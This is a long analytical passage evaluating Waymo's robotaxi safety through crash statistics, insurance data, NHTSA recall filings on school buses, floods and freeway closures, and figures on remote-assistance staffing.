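Judging whether a crash was reportable is subjective, but the federal reports record whether police were involved, which provides a rough check. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. If those percentages hold for Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, about 83 involved the police, and Waymo's rate would be about 59% below the human rate instead of 68%.

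The IIHS data can also be used to check Waymo's human benchmarks. After the same 32% correction, human drivers in the IIHS study had about 2.0 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.6 in Los Angeles, close to Waymo's benchmarks. In San Francisco they had 1.9, compared with Waymo's benchmark of 6.7. Much of that gap is probably due to geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the streets its cars use most.

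Waymo's figure is probably the better match, but the choice of benchmark matters a lot because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected at the human rate. With a San Francisco benchmark of 1.9, Waymo's reduction there would be about 65% instead of 90%, and its overall reduction would be 71% instead of 82%. Waymo would still have fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but the size of the reduction is less certain than its narrow confidence intervals suggest.

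Insurance claims do not depend on police reports and, unlike the crash studies, take account of who was liable. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study covering 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

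NAMIC, an insurance trade association, says its industry still lacks credible data on how often automated cars cause losses, how severe those losses are, and what repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

### Serious crashes and deaths

Waymo does not prominently state how many serious crashes its cars have had, but the number can be calculated from the reductions it reports. If a 94.8% reduction means 55 fewer crashes, human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance and Waymo had three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

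With only three crashes, chance could have had a large effect on the count. The standard method treats crashes as random events with a fixed average rate. If the true average for this distance were 8.8 crashes, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer, and if it were 0.62, only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. Dividing these limits by 58 gives a crash rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99% if the benchmark is right.

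Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% at 170 million miles to 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271 million. The same three crashes spread over more miles would produce all three percentages, so the rise may not reflect steady improvement. Recent crashes may also be missing, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming the injury.

A different benchmark can reverse the result. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's taxi and ride-hail drivers. Waymo's national rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times theirs, according to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*. But that estimate is based on only three crashes, and the same method gives an interval from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the New York rate. The study also compares Waymo's driving in other cities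 with that of professional drivers in New York. For injury crashes of any severity, which are more numerous, the researchers found that Waymo's rate was 67% lower, Gothamist reported.

At least one of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes how a person driving a Tesla at 98 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars and killed someone in one of them. That car then bumped a Waymo. The crash counts against Waymo because its method ignores fault, for human drivers as well as for Waymo.

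Showing that driverless cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers requires enough miles to rule out a higher death rate. If deaths occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

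In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The human rate has since been between about 1.1 and 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, the requirement falls to about 214 million miles.

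Waymo has now driven about as far as RAND's figure, but the rule applies only if there have been no fatal crashes, and there has been one. A better comparison uses the number of vehicles in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, which exclude freeways, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

Waymo's published counts imply between one and three fatal crashes, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report on another. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have at most one fatal crash about 2% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. The data therefore suggest fewer deaths than with human drivers, but they are not conclusive. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

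Simulation offers some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the crashes all came from human driving, so the simulations leave out deaths from mistakes that only an automated car would make.

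### Do the results hold in new cities?

Waymo usually enters a city in stages. Staff first drive the cars by hand to map the streets. The software then drives with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Next, employees ride with no one behind the wheel, and finally the public can ride. Waymo also limits how quickly it adds miles. In San Francisco, driverless mileage grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 2.5 million in 2023 and 13.5 million in 2024. Before each expansion, internal safety committees check that the remaining risk is within Waymo's preset targets.

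These stages are meant to expose distribution shift before many people depend on the system. If they worked badly, we would expect higher crash rates in newer markets, but the table above shows no such pattern. Austin has the lowest injury-crash rate of the five areas, and Atlanta's rate is slightly below that of Los Angeles. Atlanta's figure comes from only about seven crashes, so its true rate could be from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles. Even the upper limit is far below the benchmark of 6.44.

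Crash rates are of little use in the first months of a deployment, when distribution shift should be greatest. In 2024 Waymo drove 555,000 driverless miles in Austin and had two police-reportable crashes. That is about 3.6 crashes per million miles, 3% above the human rate in the IIHS study. But two crashes over that distance are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

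By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 900,000 miles in Austin without an injury crash to show that it was safer than human drivers there. To show the same for serious crashes, it would need about 18 million miles without one. Waymo was driving without a human driver in Atlanta by March 2025, but its first comparison for the city came in June 2026. The analysis does not yet include cities it added later in 2026. So the evidence that expansion was safe arrives long after the decision to expand, and in the meantime the company has to rely on simulation, supervised testing and reports of individual incidents.

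### Has Waymo become safer with experience?

Waymo published its first comparison of this kind in December 2023, covering 7.1 million miles. Waymo reported 85% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark at that point, and 73% fewer at 22 million miles, according to The Verge (2024). At 271 million miles, the reduction is 82%. Waymo's advantage over human drivers has not clearly changed as its mileage has grown 38-fold.

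Optimists can reply that Waymo's advantage held during that time even as its domain widened to more cities, more passengers and unfamiliar streets. Teoh and colleagues interpret their result this way. They found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate, close to the 64% reduction an earlier IIHS study had found for Google's test cars.

Pessimists can reply that a working field-data loop should have produced a visible gain. In the published version of the 7.1-million-mile study, Waymo's injury-crash rate was 80% below the human rate, or 20% of it. The reported figure is now 18%. Under the power laws from the previous section, it would have fallen to about 3% of the human rate with an exponent of 0.5, or to 14% with an exponent of 0.1.

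This calculation is only a rough guide, because Waymo changed its methods and its headline percentages from different years are not directly comparable. In October 2024 it started to count injuries of unknown severity, which added crashes to its own total. In the same release it began reweighting the human benchmark by where its cars drive. Waymo (2025) documents these changes, and anyone can download the data and apply one method to the whole period.

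Recent releases are easier to compare because Waymo's tables of injury crashes through March and June 2026 list the same nine crash types. Subtracting the March table from the June table leaves 25 crashes in the second quarter, against about 155 expected. That is an 84% reduction, compared with 83% through March. The interval for the quarter runs from about 76% to 90%, which is consistent with a modest improvement but not a large one.

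In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell by about a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, with declines in both Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo's cars may have become safer, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so the drop could be due to chance.

The cars may still be improving even if their injury rate is flat, because other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. Better software may not prevent a stopped Waymo from being hit from behind, for example. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, using a looser definition of serious. It concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

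Crashes that are more likely to be the car's own fault would be a better measure of learning, but they are now too rare to show a trend. Waymo has had only two single-vehicle injury crashes in 271 million miles. So crash rates support the claim that safety did not decline as the domain grew, but they give little evidence of how much of that was due to the field-data loop.

### Objections to the figures

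Waymo's researchers wrote most of the studies, using the company's own mileage and crash reports. But federal law requires the crash reports, and NHTSA can investigate if it suspects some are missing. An IIHS study reached a similar conclusion with its own method, though it needed Waymo's mileage, and two of its three authors had previously written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers.

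The wording of the reports is a further weakness. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' written descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model classified only seven of them that way, which Jang attributes to how the companies frame events. The IIHS researchers relied on the same descriptions to decide which vehicle had hit the other, though human readers may be harder to mislead.

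Another objection is that many of Waymo's cars are empty. In February 2026, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wrote to the US Senate Commerce Committee that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involve no passengers (The Verge, 2026). An empty car has nobody to injure, and the group argues that its passenger airbags often don't need to deploy either. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its figures include people in other vehicles and on the street.

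Jang's data show roughly how large the effect is. Someone was injured in 44% of the crashes involving an occupied driverless car, 14% of those involving an empty one, and 28% overall. If every driverless car had been occupied and 44% of all the crashes had caused an injury, there would have been about 56% more injury crashes. The same increase would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 72%. Empty cars therefore explain some of the advantage, but not most of it. They also cannot explain why Waymo has fewer police-reportable crashes.

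The same letter pointed out that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers. The share of one crash type rises when the others become rarer, even if its own rate stays the same, so this difference does not by itself show that the cars brake in ways other drivers do not expect. In Waymo's data, front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of its injury crashes and about 17% of those expected from human drivers, but Waymo has about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as expected from human drivers.

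The IIHS study separates cars that hit the vehicle in front from cars that get hit from behind. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars struck another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles struck Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. Waymo's cars may therefore get hit from behind about as often as other cars, but these data show no sign that they get hit substantially more often.

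The objection that the benchmark leaves out freeways, where human drivers had 22% of their police-reported crashes, is harder to answer. Leaving them out was fair while Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways, as they did throughout the IIHS study. Waymo has since started using freeways but says it has too few miles there for a comparison. Crash rates therefore cannot yet show how its cars perform on freeways, where they drove into construction zones in 2026.

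Even on ordinary roads, Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes tend to happen at different speed limits. Almost half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nearly a fifth of the human crashes were on non-freeway roads with limits above 45, where Waymo had none. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so researchers cannot tell how much of the difference reflects Waymo's choice of roads. The five areas also get no significant snowfall, so their crash data cannot show how safely the cars drive in winter in newer markets such as Denver.

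## Recalls and incident reports: new failures and failures that returned after a fix

Crash rates average over everything a fleet does, so they can stay low even if the cars keep failing in one situation. Incident reports and recall filings describe such failures individually. Recall filings also record when the company installed a fix, so comparing incidents before and after that date gives a rough test of whether failures found in the field-data loop are actually removed.

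Waymo issued six recalls between 2024 and August 2026, according to *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, a tally of NHTSA data, and two more that November. Its driverless cars run closely related software, so each recall covers most or all of the fleet. The number of vehicles recalled therefore reflects the size of the fleet and doesn't measure how often the fault occurs.

### Two events the software was not ready for

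On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the event for Cruise. It found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and had lost track of the woman. Pulling over after a minor side impact makes sense because it gets the car out of traffic, but moving is dangerous when a person is under the car, and the car should stay still. The software could not distinguish the two situations, so it carried out its safety routine of pulling over.

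Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after this kind of collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven only about 5 million driverless miles by then, so its own driving would probably not have revealed the fault earlier. Over the 271 million miles in Waymo's latest safety data, that rate would produce between 3 and 27 such collisions. Cruise never returned to paid driverless service, so the fix was never properly tested.

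The second event hurt nobody directly but involved many more cars. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, some for long periods, and blocked traffic. The company suspended service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's engineers had planned for dark traffic lights, which the software treats as four-way stops. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that they could go, a precaution from when the fleet was small. During the outage these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the cars waited in the road.

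The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, but not so many at once. Simple models of the long tail assume that unusual events happen to each car independently. In a power cut, every car in the city faces the same unusual event at the same time, and a backup that works for isolated cases can then fail for all of them. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about outages, so that they could proceed with fewer checks, and by revising its emergency plans. Only another large outage would show whether these changes work.

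### School buses: a failure that came from an update

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. According to its opening document, the car crossed in front of the bus, near students getting off, and then passed the stop arm on the other side.

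*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains the cause. The software already had a feature to keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of a stopped school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

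Waymo had changed one part of its system, and another part that relied on it began to behave wrongly. School buses had not changed, so this was not distribution shift in the usual sense. Developers replay old events before a release to catch such faults, but the faulty software was in wide use by mid-September. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in every car between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo also made other improvements around school buses but did not describe them.

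Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, all from before the fix was complete. NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week, so the cars drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November. That is about 0.7 citations per million miles.

The Austin school district recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars in the autumn 2025 term, and the Atlanta schools recorded six, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo had driven 21.1 million driverless miles in Austin by June 2026, so its rate there that term was at least 0.9 violations per million miles. The rate was probably several times that, since the cars drove only a fraction of those miles that autumn.

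Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin district disagreed. Five of its 19 incidents came after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo installed it gradually and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

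The district also asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. Stopping at those times would have reduced the cars' operational design domain without relying on new software to work. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo declined.

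On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier fix was adequate. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). But NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and Bot Mutiny points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

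By the end of March 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven roughly 70 million miles since the fix, about four times the distance it had driven with the faulty software. If the fix had done nothing, about 80% of the incidents up to that point would have come after it. If only 51% did, the rate per mile had fallen by about three-quarters. NHTSA's "majority" could mean either share, but it rules out a fix that removed the problem entirely.

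Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. Its cars have driven around 80 million miles in that time, leaving out the summer holidays. By the rule of three, the true rate would be below about 0.04 citations per million miles, at least 94% lower than before the fix. If Waymo is right, later changes may have worked where the first fix did not. However, the police do not see every violation, and nobody outside the company has checked the claim.

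Human error can also cause a violation. Wilson reports that in at least one case a remote worker in Michigan misidentified a school bus. A count of buses passed illegally would include this case, although the recalled software fault did not cause it.

### Floods: a car that detected the water and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

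So the car had recognized the hazard and then responded wrongly. More pictures of floods would help only if the system learned from them how to respond. Without waiting for that, Waymo barred its cars the same day from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather controls and changes to its maps. The recall in May covered 3,791 vehicles and listed this restriction as an interim remedy. On 11 May NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to describe the final remedy.

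The restriction took effect at once and did not require the software to generalize to new floods, but it depends on Waymo knowing where roads may flood. If a blocked drain floods a road that Waymo considers safe, the car will respond as it did before, unless Waymo has since changed the driving software too.

### Freeway closures: the same kind of failure after three fixes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. The first failures involving road closures in its recall filings happened five months later in Phoenix. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures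 and responded to them.

On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or may have given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out" as it neared a point where the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

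A recall of 3,871 vehicles followed in June. Waymo updated the software to recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the recall notice, reports that Waymo then issued an update meant to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but three more entered one on 9 November. The date determines whether these last three entries count as failures of the update. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars on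 US Route 101 to 5 November, a day before the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the recall notice better.

The day after the three cars entered the closed lane, according to Rivers, another Waymo tried to get past police holding back traffic on a freeway. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

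California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Its spokesperson told KQED that restrictions and corrective actions had followed the incidents of 18 May, and that the new incidents happened after those measures. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. According to Paoletto, Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 construction site involved no collisions or injuries. The company then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too.

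On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. It has no final remedy yet, and for now the cars stay off freeways. Rivers gives the number of vehicles as 4,488. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes a report that put it at 3,871, but that report probably reused the figure from the June filing.

Waymo made changes in April, June and November, but cars entered closures again about four weeks after the first change, 14 weeks after the second and three days after the third.

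### Police hand signals

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions at first but failed to stay stopped when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most human drivers would assume that the last instruction still applied. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, so there has been little time to see whether it works.

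In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan sees hand signals and police traffic breaks as part of one larger problem. He argues that driving is partly social behaviour, with far too many possible situations to write rules for, and that developers will have to solve them as they come up. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan was confused the first time he encountered one in California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

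Hogan had no earlier experience of traffic breaks, but he could work out what the police probably wanted. A driving system that could do the same would not need prior experience of every case. The Waymo on the freeway did not do this, even though the company's cars had already driven well over 200 million miles.

### What kind of fix each one was

A company can respond to a failure by retraining the system, adding a rule, or keeping the cars away from the situation. Companies seldom specify in their filings which parts of the software are learned, so the third column of the table is partly inferred from the changes they describe.

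| Failure | What the company changed | Likely kind of fix | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian (2023) | The car stays still after such a collision | Added rule | No test, as the service never resumed |
| Waymo cars stall in the power outage (2025) | Outage information and fewer requests for confirmation | New procedure | No known test on the same scale |
| School buses (2025) | Staying stopped comes before getting out of the way | Mostly an added rule | Violations continued, but Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
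| Floods (2026) | Weather limits and map changes | Smaller domain | Final remedy still owed in May 2026 |
| Freeway closures (June 2026) | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed, more remote help | Learned behaviour and added rules | Eleven more entries in the autumn |
| Freeway closures (November 2026) | No freeway driving | Smaller domain | Cannot recur while the cars stay off freeways |
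| Police hand signals (2026) | A software update | Unclear | Too recent |

The June freeway recall was the clearest attempt to improve what the cars recognize, but failures of the same kind returned within months. The restrictions were quicker and more certain, but they removed part of the service. Waymo closed its freeway service within about a year of opening it.

In the Cruise, school-bus and flood cases, the car detected the hazard, at least in part, and then did the wrong thing. Following a safety routine, accommodating buses and slowing for water are all reasonable in most situations, but each was wrong in a particular one. Waymo also gives misplaced priorities as one possible cause of the freeway entries. These failures are closer to Koopman's stop-sign example, a new combination of familiar things, than to a failure to recognize an object the car has never seen.

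### Did the patches fail to generalize?

Pessimists can point to the freeway closures, where conditions for a fix were nearly ideal. Waymo knew about the failure, had recordings of it, owned every car and could update them all. It also had a strong motive to succeed, since regulators were watching. Its cars still drove into closed lanes 11 more times in six weeks. They can add that in the school-bus case, Waymo tested its fix before releasing it and violations continued anyway. In both cases, the company's tests must have left out situations that the cars then met on the road.

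Some fixes, however, seem to have worked. Waymo's 2024 recalls concerned a pickup truck being towed at an odd angle, which two of its cars hit minutes apart, and a utility pole in an alley. Its May 2025 recall concerned collisions with gates and chains, which Waymo had addressed in a software release the previous November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. None of Waymo's later recalls concerns the same defects. This doesn't prove that the collisions stopped, but continued collisions would probably have led to another recall.

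These cases suggest that the more forms a situation takes, the less a fix for one form is likely to help with the next. A gate is a physical object that a car should not hit, whatever else is going on, while a closed lane is a temporary arrangement of cones, signs, lights and people that contractors set up differently each time. Four or five examples are too few to establish the pattern, but we would expect it if fixes generalize within a type of failure and some types are much broader than others.

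Growth in the fleet's mileage could also explain a rise in incidents. Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week in October 2025 and almost four million a week in the second quarter of 2026. If their reliability had stayed the same, weekly incidents would have roughly doubled. The table below compares the incident counts with Waymo's estimated total mileage. The estimate for autumn 2026 is based on four million miles a week, which is probably too low, so the true incident rate may be lower than shown.

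| Event | Period | Count | Estimated miles (millions) | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-bus citations before the fix | Mid-September to 17 November 2025 | 12 | 18 | 0.7 |
| School-bus citations in term time | April to early November 2026 | 0, according to Waymo | 80 | Below 0.04 |
| Entries into freeway closures | 11 April to 18 May 2026 | 13 | 21 | 0.6 |
| Entries into freeway closures | 1 October to 9 November 2026 | 11 | 23 | 0.5 |

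Per mile of total driving, Waymo's cars entered freeway closures at similar rates before and after the June recall. Total mileage is a poor denominator, though, because only freeway driving can lead to such an entry, and Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage. If a tenth of its autumn driving was on freeways, its cars entered closures almost five times per million freeway miles. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, so if its cars drove far more on freeways in the autumn, the June fix may have reduced the rate considerably.

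An even better denominator would be the number of closed lanes the cars encountered. If they encountered 10,000 during those six weeks and entered 11, they would have handled 99.9% correctly, but if they encountered only 100, the success rate would be 89%. Regulators reacted to the 11 entries because workers might be in a closed lane, but the two rates would imply very different things about how well the system had learned.

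The entries also came in clusters, with five cars on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. The thirteen entries in the spring fell on three days, so they may amount to only three separate failures, and the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 13 unrelated events. Because the cars share software, a single flaw can also cause many incidents across a fleet before anyone intervenes, whereas a human driver who misreads a set of cones usually does so alone.

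Optimists also stress that the failures caused little harm. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the autumn freeway entries. But the woman whom Cruise's car dragged was seriously hurt, and in January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation but has not linked this crash to the school-bus fault.

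The absence of injuries is reassuring but does not show that these failures are safe. Eleven entries without a collision are compatible with a true collision risk of up to about one in four per entry, even if we treat the entries as independent. But Waymo told NHTSA that its cars' sensors and ability to avoid people remained fully functional while the cars were passing school buses. That is plausible, because the cars rarely hit pedestrians and a car can break a traffic rule while still avoiding the people the rule protects.

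Human drivers break these rules too. The association of US state directors of pupil transportation estimates, from counts by bus drivers, that motorists illegally pass school buses about 40 million times a year, which is about 12 times per million miles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. Waymo's national rate was probably lower even before the fix, but the comparison is loose because bus drivers notice many violations that never lead to a citation. No similar estimate exists for how often human drivers enter closed freeway lanes.

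The optimists' best argument may be that the monitoring and reporting system worked. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood, and again a day after the May freeway entries. It fixed the school-bus fault within eight weeks of the first known case. When a human driver makes an error, no comparable process corrects every other driver. But some of the pressure to act came from outside the company. A video prompted the first school-bus investigation, the Austin district kept its own record of violations, and California imposed the freeway ban after Waymo had resumed driving there.

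The process also depends on companies telling the truth. Cruise's first accounts of the 2023 crash left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits partly because the company had withheld information, and Cruise later paid a fine to settle a federal criminal charge over a false report. Outsiders would have learned much less about the failure if another public agency had not told the state about the dragging.

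### Why case reports cannot show whether surprises are becoming rarer

Optimists expect new failures to dwindle as the fleet gains experience, and pessimists expect them to continue. The recalls may not settle which is right. Waymo had two in 2024, two in 2025 and four in 2026 as of November. Because mileage grew so fast, the rate was about one recall per 20 million miles in 2024, one per 60 million in 2025 and one per 50 million in 2026.

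These numbers are too small to show a trend. Two recalls in a year are compatible with a true average of about 0.2 to 7 a year. The decision to file also depends partly on judgement. Waymo's safety board decided on the school-bus recall two weeks after the fix was complete, after reviewing how often human drivers pass buses illegally. A company under closer scrutiny may file recalls for faults it would once have fixed quietly, so recalls could rise even if the cars were improving.

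New failures also depend on where the cars go. Waymo's cars could not enter freeway closures, for example, until they began driving on freeways. Expanding onto freeways, into wetter cities and around more schools brought them into conditions they had rarely or never met. We would have to track failures on the same streets, in the same weather, over several years to find out whether surprises were becoming rarer in familiar conditions. Recall filings cover the whole fleet and do not break down its mileage by street or weather.

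It is unclear how many kinds of failure there have been. The April entries in Phoenix involved signs for closed ramps, and the May entries in the Bay Area involved cones beside an open lane. An engineer could count these as two types of failure, which would mean that new types keep appearing, or as one type that came back, which would mean that there are fewer new types but the patches are less effective. The choice would also change the Good-Turing estimate.

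Case reports are also biased because they record failures and leave out the unfamiliar situations that the cars handled well. If a Waymo meets a fallen tree for the first time and drives around it safely, nobody files a report. The 7,000 dark junctions are one of the few public counts of such successes, and Waymo published the number only because other cars had stalled. A fair measure of novelty would need every unusual event in the logs, whether the car handled it well or badly, with the mileage, location and software version. Waymo has most of this information but does not publish it.

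## Operating logs: how much human help and restriction the cars still need

Crash rates cannot show how much of Waymo's safety is due to remote staff, detailed maps and limits on where its cars drive. Companies publish much less about these supports than about crashes, but letters to the US Senate and filings with California regulators in 2026 contain enough figures for some rough estimates.

### What remote staff can do

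In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described a typical arrangement. When a truck meets a problem such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request for help, and a person replies with information or advice. The truck acts on the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, it should still be able to reach safety, for example by pulling off the freeway.

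Waymo's system is similar. In its letter to Markey, the company wrote that the cars' requests to remote staff range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Staff do not watch the cars continuously. They reply within seconds on average, and the software usually settles the question before they do. They cannot steer a car remotely, except that a specialist can prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

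Tesla gives its staff more control. As a last resort, they can take over a stationary robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to Tesla's letter.

The companies also told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, casts doubt on this by citing a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. The office asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw delayed images, since about half of Waymo's remote staff are in the Philippines. But the worker was reportedly in Michigan, so it seems more likely that they simply misread the scene.

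That kind of error is hard for software to catch. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But it requests help partly because its software can't identify something with confidence, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

### How often the cars need help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in. Waymo said that its requests per mile had fallen "materially" but gave no figures. It argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well the system performs, which is hard to reconcile with its other argument that publishing the number would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress.

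Staffing figures put an upper limit on how much help people can give. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars that drive more than four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. That is about one person for every 43 cars, and less than two minutes of staff time per ride. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, they drive for about 200,000 hours a week, while the staff work about 12,000, so staff who each watched one car without a break could cover only about 6% of the driving. This rules out some sceptics' suspicion that remote staff are secretly driving the fleet.

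Occasional help could still be essential. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports data for the third quarter of 2026 from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. Remote staff helped Waymo's cars at 161,824 stops over 33.3 million miles, or about once every 206 miles. The cars carried no passenger for almost half of those miles. If the stops were spread evenly over all the driving, about one ride in 50 would include one.

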